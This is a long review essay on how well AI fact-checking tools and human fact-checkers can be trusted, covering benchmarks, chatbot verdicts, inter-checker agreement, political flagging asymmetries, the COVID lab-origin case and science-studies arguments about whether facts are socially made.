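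Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, however, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. Even without the summaries, OpenAI's search models linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim being tested in about 45% of their responses. Looking up a published verdict works well for a rumour that has already been checked, but success at this is little evidence of how a model would handle a rumour that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that limits this shortcut by accepting evidence only from an approved list of sources and leaving out two fact-checking sites.

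Test scores can also understate what the technology can do. Usmanova and colleagues point out that the winner of one well-known contest, AVeriTeC 2025, had to use a model with downloadable weights, run on a modest graphics card and finish checking each claim within a minute. A platform with a large budget could build a better system than the winner's score suggests.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on new facts. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company, which club a footballer plays for or what a drug label warns of. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three related OpenAI models, and six set-ups of models with downloadable weights. Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly without search. With its normal web search, it answered 93.5% correctly,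 excluding those it declined to answer. When models had to judge whether a claim was accurate, search raised scores by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

Like the newspaper articles that Xiao and Mayer falsified, an outdated claim shows no sign of error in its style. The neural network from 2021 could not detect such falsifications, but a cheap model from 2026 catches most of them, so the older criticism no longer applies on this point.

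In one test, the researchers asked Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Chriss's successor had taken over in March. In its normal setting, Luna opened no page in 54% of cases and relied on the short extracts that a search engine displays. Across all the models in a controlled version of the test, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when a model cited a page it had opened.

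Putting the right page directly into the prompt can stop a model from endorsing outdated claims, but it doesn't always work. When Walters and colleagues did this, one model that had endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims endorsed none. A smaller model still endorsed 8 of 49.

Most of the test prompts required a final line in a fixed format, which made the answers easier to mark. In a separate check, this requirement alone lowered Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Ordinary users don't ask for such a line, so they probably get worse answers than the ones in the test.

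### New events, context, sarcasm and smaller languages

Critics said the older classifiers couldn't cope with new events, missing context or sarcasm. Walters and colleagues' results suggest that current models handle new events fairly well once there is an authoritative page to find, but there may be no such page in the first hours of a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts on a flood of AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures from other wars.

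A year later the results were more mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Grok sometimes missed manipulated images during the 2026 conflict. At other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh, which published 92 fact-checks and reports between 28 February and 8 April. These replies can't be used to estimate Grok's error rate, because they were selected for mentioning Factnameh. But they suggest that a chatbot's performance in a war depends partly on whether human fact-checkers are still working.

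Chatbots have an advantage over two-label classifiers on context because they can explain that a claim is partly right. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about. They also ran a sample of the same posts through Perplexity's search model, whose verdicts matched about four-fifths of Grok's clear verdicts, true or false. Of the posts with mixed verdicts from Grok, Perplexity reached a conclusion on 167 and rated the central claim accurate in 100. Like fact-checkers, the two systems evidently differ on how much context a true claim can omit and still be rated true.

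Sarcasm is harder to assess because neither DeVerna's team nor Walters's reports a separate score for sarcastic posts. A current chatbot can usually explain a joke and is probably better at this than the old classifiers. It is also unclear what a sarcasm score should count. Wack and Warren used Anthropic's Claude to sort requests to Grok, and it classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Two other research teams had put the share of humorous requests or answers at about 5% and 10%, although they counted slightly different things.

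Models, at least the cheaper ones, are still weaker in smaller languages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found this weakness in five older models tested on 61,500 claims in 30 languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models were also worse at matching claims to existing fact-checks when the text wasn't in English.

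*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tests how models perform when the evidence is poor. The researchers gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages and damaged the accompanying articles to imitate the incomplete and misleading material that a search turns up. Accuracy fell more in the languages with less training data, though translating Greek and Romanian into English recovered part of the loss. The researchers conclude that scores on clean evidence substantially overstate how reliable small models would be in practice. The largest models may well do better, but a platform checking millions of posts has a strong incentive to use a small one.

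A model may also perform differently from the product built on it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts in an early version of the study that Wack and Warren cite. The Grok account on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64%). Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface did better, and didn't differ significantly from the fact-checkers. A hundred posts is a small sample, and on a later sample of 188 the gap between the account and the fact-checkers nearly disappeared. Still, testing a model through its programming interface is not quite the same as testing the product that X users talk to.

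### What readers do with the verdicts

A correct verdict is useful only if it helps somebody. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that participants believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

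ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only three as true and four as false, and was unsure about the other 13. For the task of flagging false headlines, these results give a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86, which would look respectable in a benchmark report.

Yet ChatGPT's answers didn't improve discernment. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see them than among those who saw none, a difference small enough to be chance. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false dropped by almost 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, a part of the job that ChatGPT's high F1 didn't measure.

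ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, and later experiments with better models had better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed political headlines with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. The researchers gave the chatbot either a left-leaning or a right-leaning slant. It judged 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the slant, the experiment and whether the headlines were true. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after discussing it.

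| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly followed the chatbot's judgment, whether it called a headline true or false, and its political slant made little difference. In this case, a test score does help predict the chatbot's effect on trust. Based on the first experiment's averages, a chatbot that judged 85% of true headlines correctly would raise average trust in true headlines by about 0.65 points. One that judged half of them correctly would leave average trust roughly unchanged.

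The experiment probably makes chatbots in general look more effective than they are. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the researchers had told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up the answer. Participants also had to talk to it before they could continue. No separate group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from thinking again.

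Renault and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,592 Americans and also found that chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. A benchmark can't detect such an effect, because a verdict is equally accurate whichever chatbot is named as its source.

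The benefit may also last only as long as people keep using the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot corrected particular beliefs but didn't make people better at spotting falsehoods by themselves. Whether that matters depends on the tool's purpose. Reducing false beliefs now may be enough for a platform, but a school would want students to learn to spot falsehoods without help.

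### How far the claim holds

Scholars often overstate the claim that a high test score doesn't predict good results in use. A low score is a very good reason not to use a tool, and results from He and colleagues imply that readers benefit from every extra verdict a chatbot gets right. If a claim has a settled answer on a page that a current model can find, a model that does well in a test will probably do well in use, as long as it opens the page.

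The claim fits the trained classifiers of the early 2020s much better, and it still fits any tool whose test differs from its actual use in base rate, language or quality of evidence. A platform can reduce these differences with a better benchmark, by testing the tool on a random sample of its own posts and reporting precision for each language.

A benchmark also can't measure how a tool affects people who take no part in the test. Indicator, a news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on how Community Notes changed after Grok arrived on X. Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before the launch and compared it with the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all lower than projected. Something else may have contributed, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar drop in notes, don't claim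 that Grok caused it.

If Grok did draw people away, how much is lost depends on whether it replaces what they used to do. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts in Wack and Warren's data carried a visible note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for each of those, typically within seconds, so its coverage is much wider. But only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. A reader who gets a correct verdict without a source cannot tell it from a wrong one, yet an accuracy score counts correct answers the same whether or not they give a source.

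## How far can fact-checkers' verdicts serve as the standard of truth?

Most tests of these tools count a tool as right when it agrees with a fact-checker, so a score can be no more trustworthy than the verdicts behind it. How trustworthy the verdicts are is largely an empirical question, and researchers have studied whether fact-checkers agree about the same claim, whether they choose claims evenly and whether they are right. There is far more evidence on agreement than on accuracy, because checking a fact-checker's verdict requires another way of finding the truth.

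### Do fact-checkers agree?

In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared what PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker had written about candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the Post 325, but only 77 statements clearly appeared in both collections, which is 24% of the Post's checks and 7% of PolitiFact's. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lim found that the two outlets agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less on statements in the ambiguous middle of the rating scale.

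Earlier research found mixed evidence on whether fact-checkers agree with one another. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, found that they gave consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. Morgan Marietta and colleagues examined fact-checks on climate change, the national debt and the influence of racism. Fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed claims about racism's influence. All these researchers collected small samples by hand.

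Lee and colleagues instead used software to pair similarly worded claims from 11,639 Snopes fact-checks and 10,710 PolitiFact fact-checks, published between January 2016 and August 2022. The software found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%. The two outlets had given the same rating in 521 of these pairs, or 70%, counting PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" as "False". The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

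| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories | 98 | Snopes can rate an item "Miscaptioned", "Scam" or "Satire" |
| The outlets stressed different facts | 59 | Did Congress vote itself a 21% pay rise? Snopes said "False", because salaries hadn't changed since 2009. PolitiFact said "Mostly False", because office budgets had gone up |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 | Snopes rated it true that five people died in the Capitol riot; PolitiFact rated it false that only one did |
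| One outlet published earlier | 13 | Snopes called a rumour that the rapper DMX had a Covid vaccination days before his heart attack "Unproven"; three days later PolitiFact called it "False" |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | The outlets read "anyone" differently in a column by the politician Ben Carson about voter fraud |

Lee and colleagues therefore report just one real contradiction among 749 claims. That is a fair summary for readers of the articles, since the two on congressional pay contain much the same facts, but it understates the disagreement for anyone training a classifier, which learns from the ratings. Even when the researchers merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", the ratings in 26% of the pairs still didn't match.

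The pairing software also made mistakes. In an appendix on matching claims, Lee and colleagues tested it on Lim's hand-labelled data, and about a quarter of the pairs it proposed were wrong. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, so two unrelated claims that were both rated false could have been counted as agreement. If the software was as inaccurate on the Snopes claims, removing every wrong pair would still leave agreement at about 70%, because the wrong pairs add to agreement and disagreement in similar proportions.

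*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison with Lim, as it covers the same two outlets' checks of Donald Trump's statements as president. For the 109 statements with a severity rating from both outlets, the ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Nearly everything that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire" also got a severe rating from the Post, but the Post's ratings of PolitiFact's "Half True" statements were scattered almost at random. For example, PolitiFact rated Trump's boast of having won awards for environmental protection "Half True", because he had once received an award for donating land, while the Post gave it the maximum four Pinocchios.

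Markowitz and colleagues found that PolitiFact and the Post almost always agreed on whether a statement was false. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. But the database left out anything that the Post had judged true, so if PolitiFact called such a statement false, the study would have recorded only that the Post hadn't listed it.

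These results conflict less than one would expect from the arguments over them. Fact-checkers mostly agree about plain falsehoods and often disagree about half-truths, so a study's result depends on how many half-truths are in its sample and how finely it divides the rating scale. Lim studied politicians, who choose their words carefully, while Snopes also covers viral rumours and scams.

A classifier with two categories needs a boundary somewhere in the middle range of verdicts. Nielsen and McConville put theirs between "mostly true" and "half true", close to where fact-checkers are least consistent. They also dropped claims with conflicting verdicts, but if other fact-checkers check the same claims as rarely as Snopes and PolitiFact do, most of the "unanimous" claims have had only one fact-checker.

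*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problems of pairing and scales by giving all the fact-checkers the same task. Three experienced freelancers researched 207 articles, mostly ones that Facebook's software had flagged as potentially false, political, health-related or viral. They spent up to half an hour on each article and rated it true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three chose the same category for 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and each chose a different category for 9%. The average correlation between their more detailed accuracy ratings was 0.62 for all articles and 0.56 for political ones.

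The fact-checkers had discussed their disagreements on a trial batch, and the researchers judged these to be reasoned differences rather than carelessness. Agreement was lower than between Snopes and PolitiFact, probably because the freelancers couldn't choose what to check. A newsroom can drop a claim that turns out to be too unclear to rate, so it never enters a dataset. Allen and colleagues warn against using a single fact-checker's ratings as ground truth for machine learning, which they say developers often do.

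Some researchers, including Verhoeven's team, rate whole publishers instead of single claims. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings, which together covered 11,520 websites. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the experts broadly agreed about which of two sites was better. But this agreement doesn't settle what score a site needs to be acceptable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, treats a score below 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a failure to meet basic standards. With this cut-off, 80% of the sites in one of the other sets would fail, compared with 29% in another, partly because the sets cover different sites.

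Readers can infer little about an individual article from its outlet's rating, even a good one. The Chicago Tribune, which published the misleading headline about the doctor's death, scores a respectable 0.87 on the scale Lin and colleagues built by combining the ratings.

### How do they choose what to check?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) attacked fact-checkers' methods as a whole. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions about events that haven't happened. They thought fact-checkers do both because they assume facts are unambiguous, an assumption that leaves no room for real political debate about them. They also argued that fact-checkers select statements in a way no scientist would accept.

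In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had committed the same fault by drawing examples from organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also took the agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015) objected in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias would explain the agreement just as well.

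*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021) supports the complaint about compound statements. It examined a random sample of 858 checks and judged that PolitiFact did well in general, but found that 279 of them (33%) gave one rating to a statement that made several claims. The post about the flu jab is such a statement, since it is right that a study exists but wrong about what the study found. A single rating doesn't show a model which of these claims the rating is based on.

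The complaint about selection is also correct, though it would be hard to do better, because nobody has a complete list of what politicians and users say from which to draw a random sample. Markowitz and colleagues describe how fact-checkers choose claims instead. PolitiFact looks for statements that are checkable, significant, and likely to spread and to make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. The Post relies heavily on readers' suggestions. FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim if it looks true. In a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump, FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes eight.

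Uneven selection of claims makes totals misleading, even when every verdict is correct. A count of a politician's "False" ratings is therefore poor evidence of how often that politician speaks falsely. Uneven selection also affects any model trained on the collection. In Lee's data, about 29% of Snopes's verdicts were "True" or "Mostly True", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. Two classifiers trained on these archives would start with quite different estimates of how often claims are false, even if the outlets agreed on every claim they both checked.

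### Does unequal flagging show political bias?

American conservatives have long complained that platforms and fact-checkers single them out. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Users who had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times more likely to be suspended later than those who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation*.

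The pro-Trump users had also shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites instead of experts. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries, showed a similar link between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a politically neutral policy against misinformation would still penalise one side more.

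Suppose, for example, that 4% of one party's posts and 1% of the other's are misinformation. A tool catches 80% of the misinformation and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts, whichever party they come from. In 10,000 posts from each party, it flags 416 from the first and 179 from the second, although it treats both alike. But 77% of the first party's flags are correct, and only 45% of the second's. Members of the second party would therefore have better reason to dispute any given flag, even though their party receives fewer.

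The study shows that unequal suspensions aren't proof of bias, but Twitter could also have been biased. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* therefore goes too far in taking the study as confirmation that moderation seems to target dangerous nonsense and not ideology. The researchers rated websites rather than individual posts, and the suspended accounts may have broken other rules. The researchers also estimated that pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots.

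Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, where users judge posts. They examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
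| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394.

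Renault and colleagues' result is good evidence against the theory that left-leaning fact-checkers produced the whole imbalance, but their claim that it can't be due to political bias among the raters is a little too strong. A note on a Republican's post needs support from people who tend to side with Republicans, and likewise for Democrats. If one side's raters were more willing to approve corrections of their own side's posts, that side would collect more notes even if both shared the same amount of misinformation. The study doesn't test for this, though the difference in willingness would have to be large to account for the whole gap.

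### Can a small crowd do as well?

Allen and colleagues also showed their 207 articles to 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, spending about 36 seconds on each. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

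When participants could see who had published an article, the average rating from eight people correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from the three fact-checkers. This wasn't significantly lower than the correlation of 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62. A group of ten costs about 90 cents an article.

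The comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it is, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. By a rough calculation, a fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as much as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. On that basis, 22 amateurs nearly match one more professional, which is still impressive given that they did no research.

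The crowd also struggled where the professionals did. When the researchers paired an article that most of the fact-checkers had rated true with one that they had not, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher about 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% for the rest. Crowds could therefore take over a good deal of routine work, but they can't settle the cases that divide professionals.

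Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. That could mean the fact-checkers leaned left, or that the Democrats in this sample, which wasn't nationally representative, judged more accurately. Within both parties, people who knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers' ratings only reflected partisan preference, well-informed Republicans should have agreed with them less than other Republicans did.

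Balancing a crowd is simple with two parties of similar size, but Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority. They also warn that a crowd might do worse when facts are changing quickly, as they were in 2020. In addition, they couldn't audit how Facebook had chosen the articles.

### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

Agreement on a verdict is least reassuring when everyone relies on the same sources. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, prominent virologists argued publicly that the virus had a natural origin and showed no sign of engineering. In September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had worked in Hong Kong, told Fox News that the virus was made in a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" after consulting researchers who said that this was impossible. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to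 the list of false claims it would remove.

On 14 May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in the journal Science that a natural spillover and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations, and called for a proper investigation. Three days later PolitiFact removed its verdict from its database, explaining that its sources' assertion had become more widely disputed. It kept an archived copy of the article online. On 26 May Facebook stopped removing the claim.

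Nobody discovered the origin of the virus in those two weeks, and PolitiFact didn't say that Yan had been right. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization still thought the available evidence favoured a natural spillover, but couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. PolitiFact's original mistake was to treat a claim without good evidence as one that scientists had disproved. If it had rated the claim "Unproven", as Snopes did with the DMX rumour, it would not have needed to retract the rating.

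People in the dispute also often conflated the claim that the virus was engineered with the claim that it leaked from a laboratory. A laboratory could accidentally release a natural virus that researchers had collected from a bat. PolitiFact's verdict and Facebook's rule were both about a man-made virus, so neither strictly covered such a leak. But software that pairs claims by similar wording could easily match a post about a leak to the verdict on engineering, much as Lee's software paired two different claims about deaths at the Capitol.

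A model trained in early 2021 on data like the Bristol team's would have learned to treat every tweet that the software linked to Yan's claim as misinformation, including a biologist's request for an investigation. If the model also used information about who was posting, it could become more likely to flag unrelated posts from accounts that had discussed the subject. Using only unanimous verdicts wouldn't have helped, because fact-checkers who consult the same virologists are likely to agree.

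PolitiFact could withdraw its verdict in a day, but copies of a dataset stay on other people's computers, and a trained model doesn't change until somebody retrains it. On an old test set, a model would lose a point for answering "nobody knows yet" and gain one for repeating the withdrawn verdict. A chatbot with web search can find the retraction if it reads the note at the top of the archived page. Developers could limit the damage by storing each verdict's date, source and original wording with the label, and by keeping "unproven" as a separate category.

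One famous case doesn't show how often fact-checkers are wrong, and independent tests are rare. Markowitz and his three co-authors researched ten of Trump's statements without consulting any fact-checker. All four reached the same verdict on eight statements, and three agreed on the other two. Their results supported the fact-checkers' published verdicts. Ten statements is a very small sample, but the method is sound and other researchers could repeat it on several hundred.

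### What are fact-checkers experts in?

PolitiFact's journalists had to find experts on viruses, understand what they said and explain it to readers. They were not virologists themselves and didn't claim to be. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, uses the term "knowledge intermediaries" for people who carry knowledge from the experts who produce it to citizens. Williams's examples are mostly journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, but the description fits fact-checkers well.

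Williams distinguishes two kinds of trustworthiness. Information is internally trustworthy when fellow experts have good reason to rely on it, for instance because they know the data and methods behind it. It is externally trustworthy when lay people have good reason to rely on it. Most lay people can't assess the methods, so they need other signs that the information is reliable. A good intermediary knows what a particular audience worries about and already believes. An immunologist might answer the flu post by explaining why the vaccine can't cause flu. A fact-checker would also look up the study and explain what the "one in ten" had really suffered, because a worried parent needs to know that.

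If this is right, fact-checkers are experts, but mainly in tracing claims, weighing sources and explaining. Their verdicts should then be most reliable where the evidence is public and settled, such as the salary of a member of Congress, and least reliable where specialists are divided or have been overconfident. The pattern of agreement and the laboratory case both fit this view. A dataset that gives the pay claim and the virus claim the same label and weight doesn't record this difference in reliability.

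Williams also describes a circular problem facing anyone who builds such a tool. The builders can't know that the items labelled misinformation really are misinformation unless they know that the process that selected them is reliable, and they can't know that without already knowing that the items are misinformation. Williams argues that deferring to expert consensus doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide which consensus counts, and experts sometimes agree for practical reasons or change their minds.

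Many claims can be checked without relying on fact-checkers' verdicts. Anyone can look up congressional salaries, for example, without asking PolitiFact. Balanced crowds, rival fact-checkers and later events also provide partial checks, and though each can be wrong, they tend to be wrong for different reasons. These checks help only to the extent that they are independent, and rival fact-checkers are not always independent of each other. PolitiFact, for example, cited Snopes in its article on DMX. Verdicts are hardest to check on new and contested questions, where there is little else to consult. Williams accepts that some misinformation is obvious, and worries mainly about tools that extend the same confidence to disputed cases.

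Williams's remedy is to let intermediaries contest one another in public, with AI as one participant among many and never the final judge. The paper has little evidence that this works better, and Williams mostly says it is "plausible to presume" that specialisation produces good intermediaries. Williams also acknowledges a "symmetry problem", which is that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to earn trust, and some already do. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, reports that authoritarian states are increasingly adopting the fact-checking format for their own ends, and expects generative AI to speed this up. A developer who collects verdicts from every site that calls itself a fact-checker could end up training a model on propaganda.

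Williams doubts that there is usually a neutral way to tell the two apart. Fact-checkers have tried to create one. The International Fact-Checking Network and its European counterpart send outside assessors to examine organisations that want their approval. For *Studying the Work of External Assessors Behind Fact-Checking Organizations*, Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 of these assessors and advisory board members about how they help to establish credibility. An assessor can see whether an organisation names its sources, discloses its funding and corrects its mistakes, which would catch many impostors. But these checks test conduct, so a conscientious fact-checker who quoted overconfident virologists by name in September 2020 could have passed them all.

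## If facts are socially made, on what grounds can a tool call a claim false?

A fact-checker who quoted overconfident virologists in September 2020 made a mistake that better evidence could expose. STS scholars raised a more general doubt, because their best-known studies deal with facts that hardly anyone expects to be overturned. If people had to make even those facts, with money, instruments and persuasion, then a platform that demotes a post as false may seem to favour one group's product over another's. Whether that follows depends on what the sociologists meant by "made".

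### How a laboratory makes a fact

From 1975 to 1977 the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour observed biochemists in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, much as an anthropologist might observe a village. He and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote up the results in *Laboratory Life* (1979). Their main example is TRF, a hormone through which the brain regulates the thyroid gland. In 1969, after years of work on huge numbers of animal brains, two rival teams established that it consists of three amino acids.

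Latour and Woolgar traced how scientists' sentences about the hormone TRF changed. Early papers offered conjectures, and later ones made claims with qualifications, such as who had done the test and what doubts remained. As rivals failed to undermine the claim, writers dropped the qualifications and stated it plainly, as a textbook would. Eventually scientists stopped stating it at all and just used synthetic TRF in other experiments. "Construction" refers to this whole process, in which a team's suspicion becomes something everyone takes for granted.

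Latour and Woolgar denied that they were abolishing facts or reality. Their point was that scientists could not settle the dispute by appealing to the hormone's real structure while they still disagreed about what it was. Only once the scientists agreed could they give the structure as the reason for their agreement. For the 1986 edition, Latour and Woolgar removed "social" from the subtitle, which had been *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*.

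Fact-checkers' verdicts also lose their qualifications when they become ground truth. PolitiFact's article on what certain researchers thought in September 2020 would become a spreadsheet cell containing the word "misinformation". A script simply discards the qualifications, whereas the claim about TRF lost its own because competitors with every motive to attack it had failed to refute it. *Laboratory Life* therefore gives a reader more reason to distrust the label than the hormone, although both are socially made.

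### Symmetry as a rule of method

The British sociologist David Bloor set out the symmetry rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Historians had tended to attribute errors to prejudice or self-interest, and true beliefs to the evidence alone. Bloor wanted the same types of cause to explain both. If a sociologist explains a parent's belief in the flu rumour by pointing to the people the parent trusts, the sociologist should also ask whom the immunologist trusts, because the immunologist has personally tested very little of what he knows about vaccines.

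Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, explain why the method needs a rule like symmetry. Anyone who studies how scientists reach a consensus has to set the outcome aside. Otherwise the explanation is circular: the scientists agreed because the claim was true, and we know it is true because they agreed. Symmetry in this sense resembles blinding in a drug trial, where a doctor who doesn't know which patients got the drug isn't claiming that the drug and the placebo work equally well.

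Some sociologists did go further. Barry Barnes and Bloor argued in 1982 that all beliefs are on a par in the causes of their credibility. They denied that all beliefs are equally true, but they also held that no standard of reasoning is rational independently of the communities that use it. That is relativism as a conclusion, and it needs its own argument, because setting truth aside at the start of a study can't show that there was none to find.

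### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

The historian of science Donna Haraway attacked both relativism and the usual picture of objectivity in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She called the idea of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick", because every observer has a body, a position and instruments that show some things and hide others. She thought relativism was the same trick, because a person who declares all viewpoints equal also avoids answering for her own. She wanted people to give faithful accounts of a real world while acknowledging the position they see it from.

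The philosopher Sandra Harding developed a similar idea into a method she called strong objectivity, notably in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). Replication and peer review are good at removing biases that differ between researchers, because someone with a different bias will notice them, but bad at removing assumptions that all researchers share. Harding therefore proposed starting inquiries with the lives of people whom institutions overlook, and examining researchers as closely as the people they study. She accepted that beliefs vary with social position but denied that they are all equally good.

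For example, the main Covid vaccine trials didn't collect data on menstrual cycles. In 2021 women began reporting late or heavy periods after vaccination, and it was easy to confuse these reports with the false rumour that the vaccines cause infertility. Alison Edelman and colleagues then examined the cycle records of nearly 4,000 American women, and reported in 2022 that vaccination lengthened a cycle by less than a day on average. The women were in a position to notice a small effect that the trials had not measured, but it took measurements to establish it.

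### Why "made" doesn't mean "no better than any other"

The sceptical argument against a misinformation label can be set out in four steps:

- Contingent social processes produce every verdict that a claim is false.
- If such processes produced a verdict, they explain why people accept it, and the state of the world does not.
- If the state of the world doesn't explain why people accept a verdict, the verdict is no better supported than its opposite.
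- So no verdict has better standing than any other.

STS has good evidence that social processes produce verdicts on claims, but the assumption that the world therefore has no influence on those verdicts is weak. A blind trial of a flu vaccine is social from beginning to end. A company pays for it, a committee approves it, nurses recruit the volunteers and statisticians argue about the analysis. Yet if the vaccine gave one person in ten the flu, tests would find many more infections in the vaccinated group, and the result would change. A rumour that the vaccine causes flu would circulate in the same words either way. The trial is better evidence because people designed it so that its result would depend on whether the vaccine causes flu.

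One way to assess a verdict of "false" is to ask whether the same process would have led to a different verdict if the claim had been true. A verdict's origins matter when they bear on that question, even though philosophers warn against judging a belief by its origin, which they call the genetic fallacy. If a fact-checker would have written "false" whatever the evidence, her verdict deserves little weight even when she is right. A sociologist can therefore cast doubt on a particular verdict by showing how it came about. Nobody can cast doubt on all verdicts at once in this way, because the sociologist's own interviews and observations are also products of social processes.

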